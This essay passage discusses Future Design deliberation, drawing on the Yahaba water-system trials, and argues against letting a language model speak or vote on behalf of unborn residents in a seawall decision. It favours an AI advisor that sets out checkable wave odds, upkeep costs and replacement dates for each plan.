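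The present-day groups mostly tried to fix current problems, while the 2060 groups tended to start from the town's strengths and give priority to harder tasks that would take longer. The 2060 groups' approach could be useful after a disaster, when officials and survivors both face urgent problems. But it could also be cruel to ask a bereaved family to imagine 2060 during the first autumn after the disaster.

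Yahaba's residents also accepted a 6% rise in water charges to help renew the system, which Saijo presents as a success of this way of thinking. The increase is the closest parallel to seawall upkeep in the Yahaba work, because present users agreed to pay so that later ones wouldn't inherit failing pipes. But the town had been running workshops on its water supply for years before 2015, and people who have seen the state of the pipes may agree to pay without imagining themselves as future residents.

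The Yahaba trial involved a few small groups in one town, so personalities could explain some of the difference between groups. Nobody can yet check whether the groups speaking as residents of 2060 guessed right. The stronger claim for Future Design is that it changes what people notice and what they are willing to give up. For a seawall, organizers should put supporters and opponents in the same future group and give them the upkeep costs and the chances of a wave. If they still disagree when they speak as residents of 2075, the council will know that concern for later generations isn't enough to resolve the dispute.

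### An AI voice for the unborn

A town could give the same role to a language model, asking it to speak as a resident of 2085 at every meeting. This would cost almost nothing and wouldn't take up anyone's evenings. The model could also process flood tables and population forecasts that no volunteer would read.

Unlike a living resident, a resident of 2085 can't correct an AI that answers for her. By the time she could object, the wall would be 50 years old. The model has also learned from text by people who lived before her, so its "resident of 2085" will mostly express what people today imagine such a person would say, in fluent prose that makes the guess sound like her own words.

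Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that an AI summary of what a living public wants is always an interpretation, because a public has no single will to measure. They say such summaries should therefore guide decisions but never bind anyone, and that people must be able to recognize themselves in the result. Unborn people can't do that, so the case against giving the AI binding power is even stronger for them than for the living.

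People today could also use the AI to support their own side. A prefecture that wants a high wall might ask the model to speak as a woman who lost her parents to a wave in 2070. Opponents could ask for a man who grew up on a beach in a town where no wave ever came. Both characters are plausible, and each supports whoever wrote the prompt. By the earlier arithmetic, no Level 1 wave arrives within 50 years in about 72 futures out of 100, so a council that heard only from the woman would get a distorted picture of the odds. If it heard only from the man, it might forget what the other 28 futures are like.

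Counting the AI's answers as votes would be worse. In the invented town where 55 households want a high wall and 45 want to move uphill, 11 votes for moving, cast on behalf of the unborn, would reverse the result, 56 to 55. Whoever wrote the prompt behind those 11 votes would decide the outcome. Giving the unborn more votes because there will be so many of them would only increase that person's influence.

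Researchers could partly test whether an AI can predict what future residents will want. They could train a model only on text from before 1975, ask it what residents of a coastal town would want in 2025, and compare its answers with surveys of the people who live there. If its predictions were no better than those the town's elders made in 1975, there would be little reason to rely on later models' predictions. A good result would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the next 50 years will be as predictable as the last 50.

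An AI advisor can do more good by describing how each plan would affect future residents than by speaking as if it were one of them. People who don't exist yet have no preferences to report, and their values are guesswork. Some of their interests are much easier to foresee, such as surviving a wave at night and not inheriting a wall that the town can't afford to repair. For each plan, the advisor could list the chance of a wave in each decade, the upkeep cost per resident in 2045 and 2075, the year the wall will need replacing, and the options the plan would permanently rule out. Residents on both sides can check such a list and argue in their own names about what follows from it.
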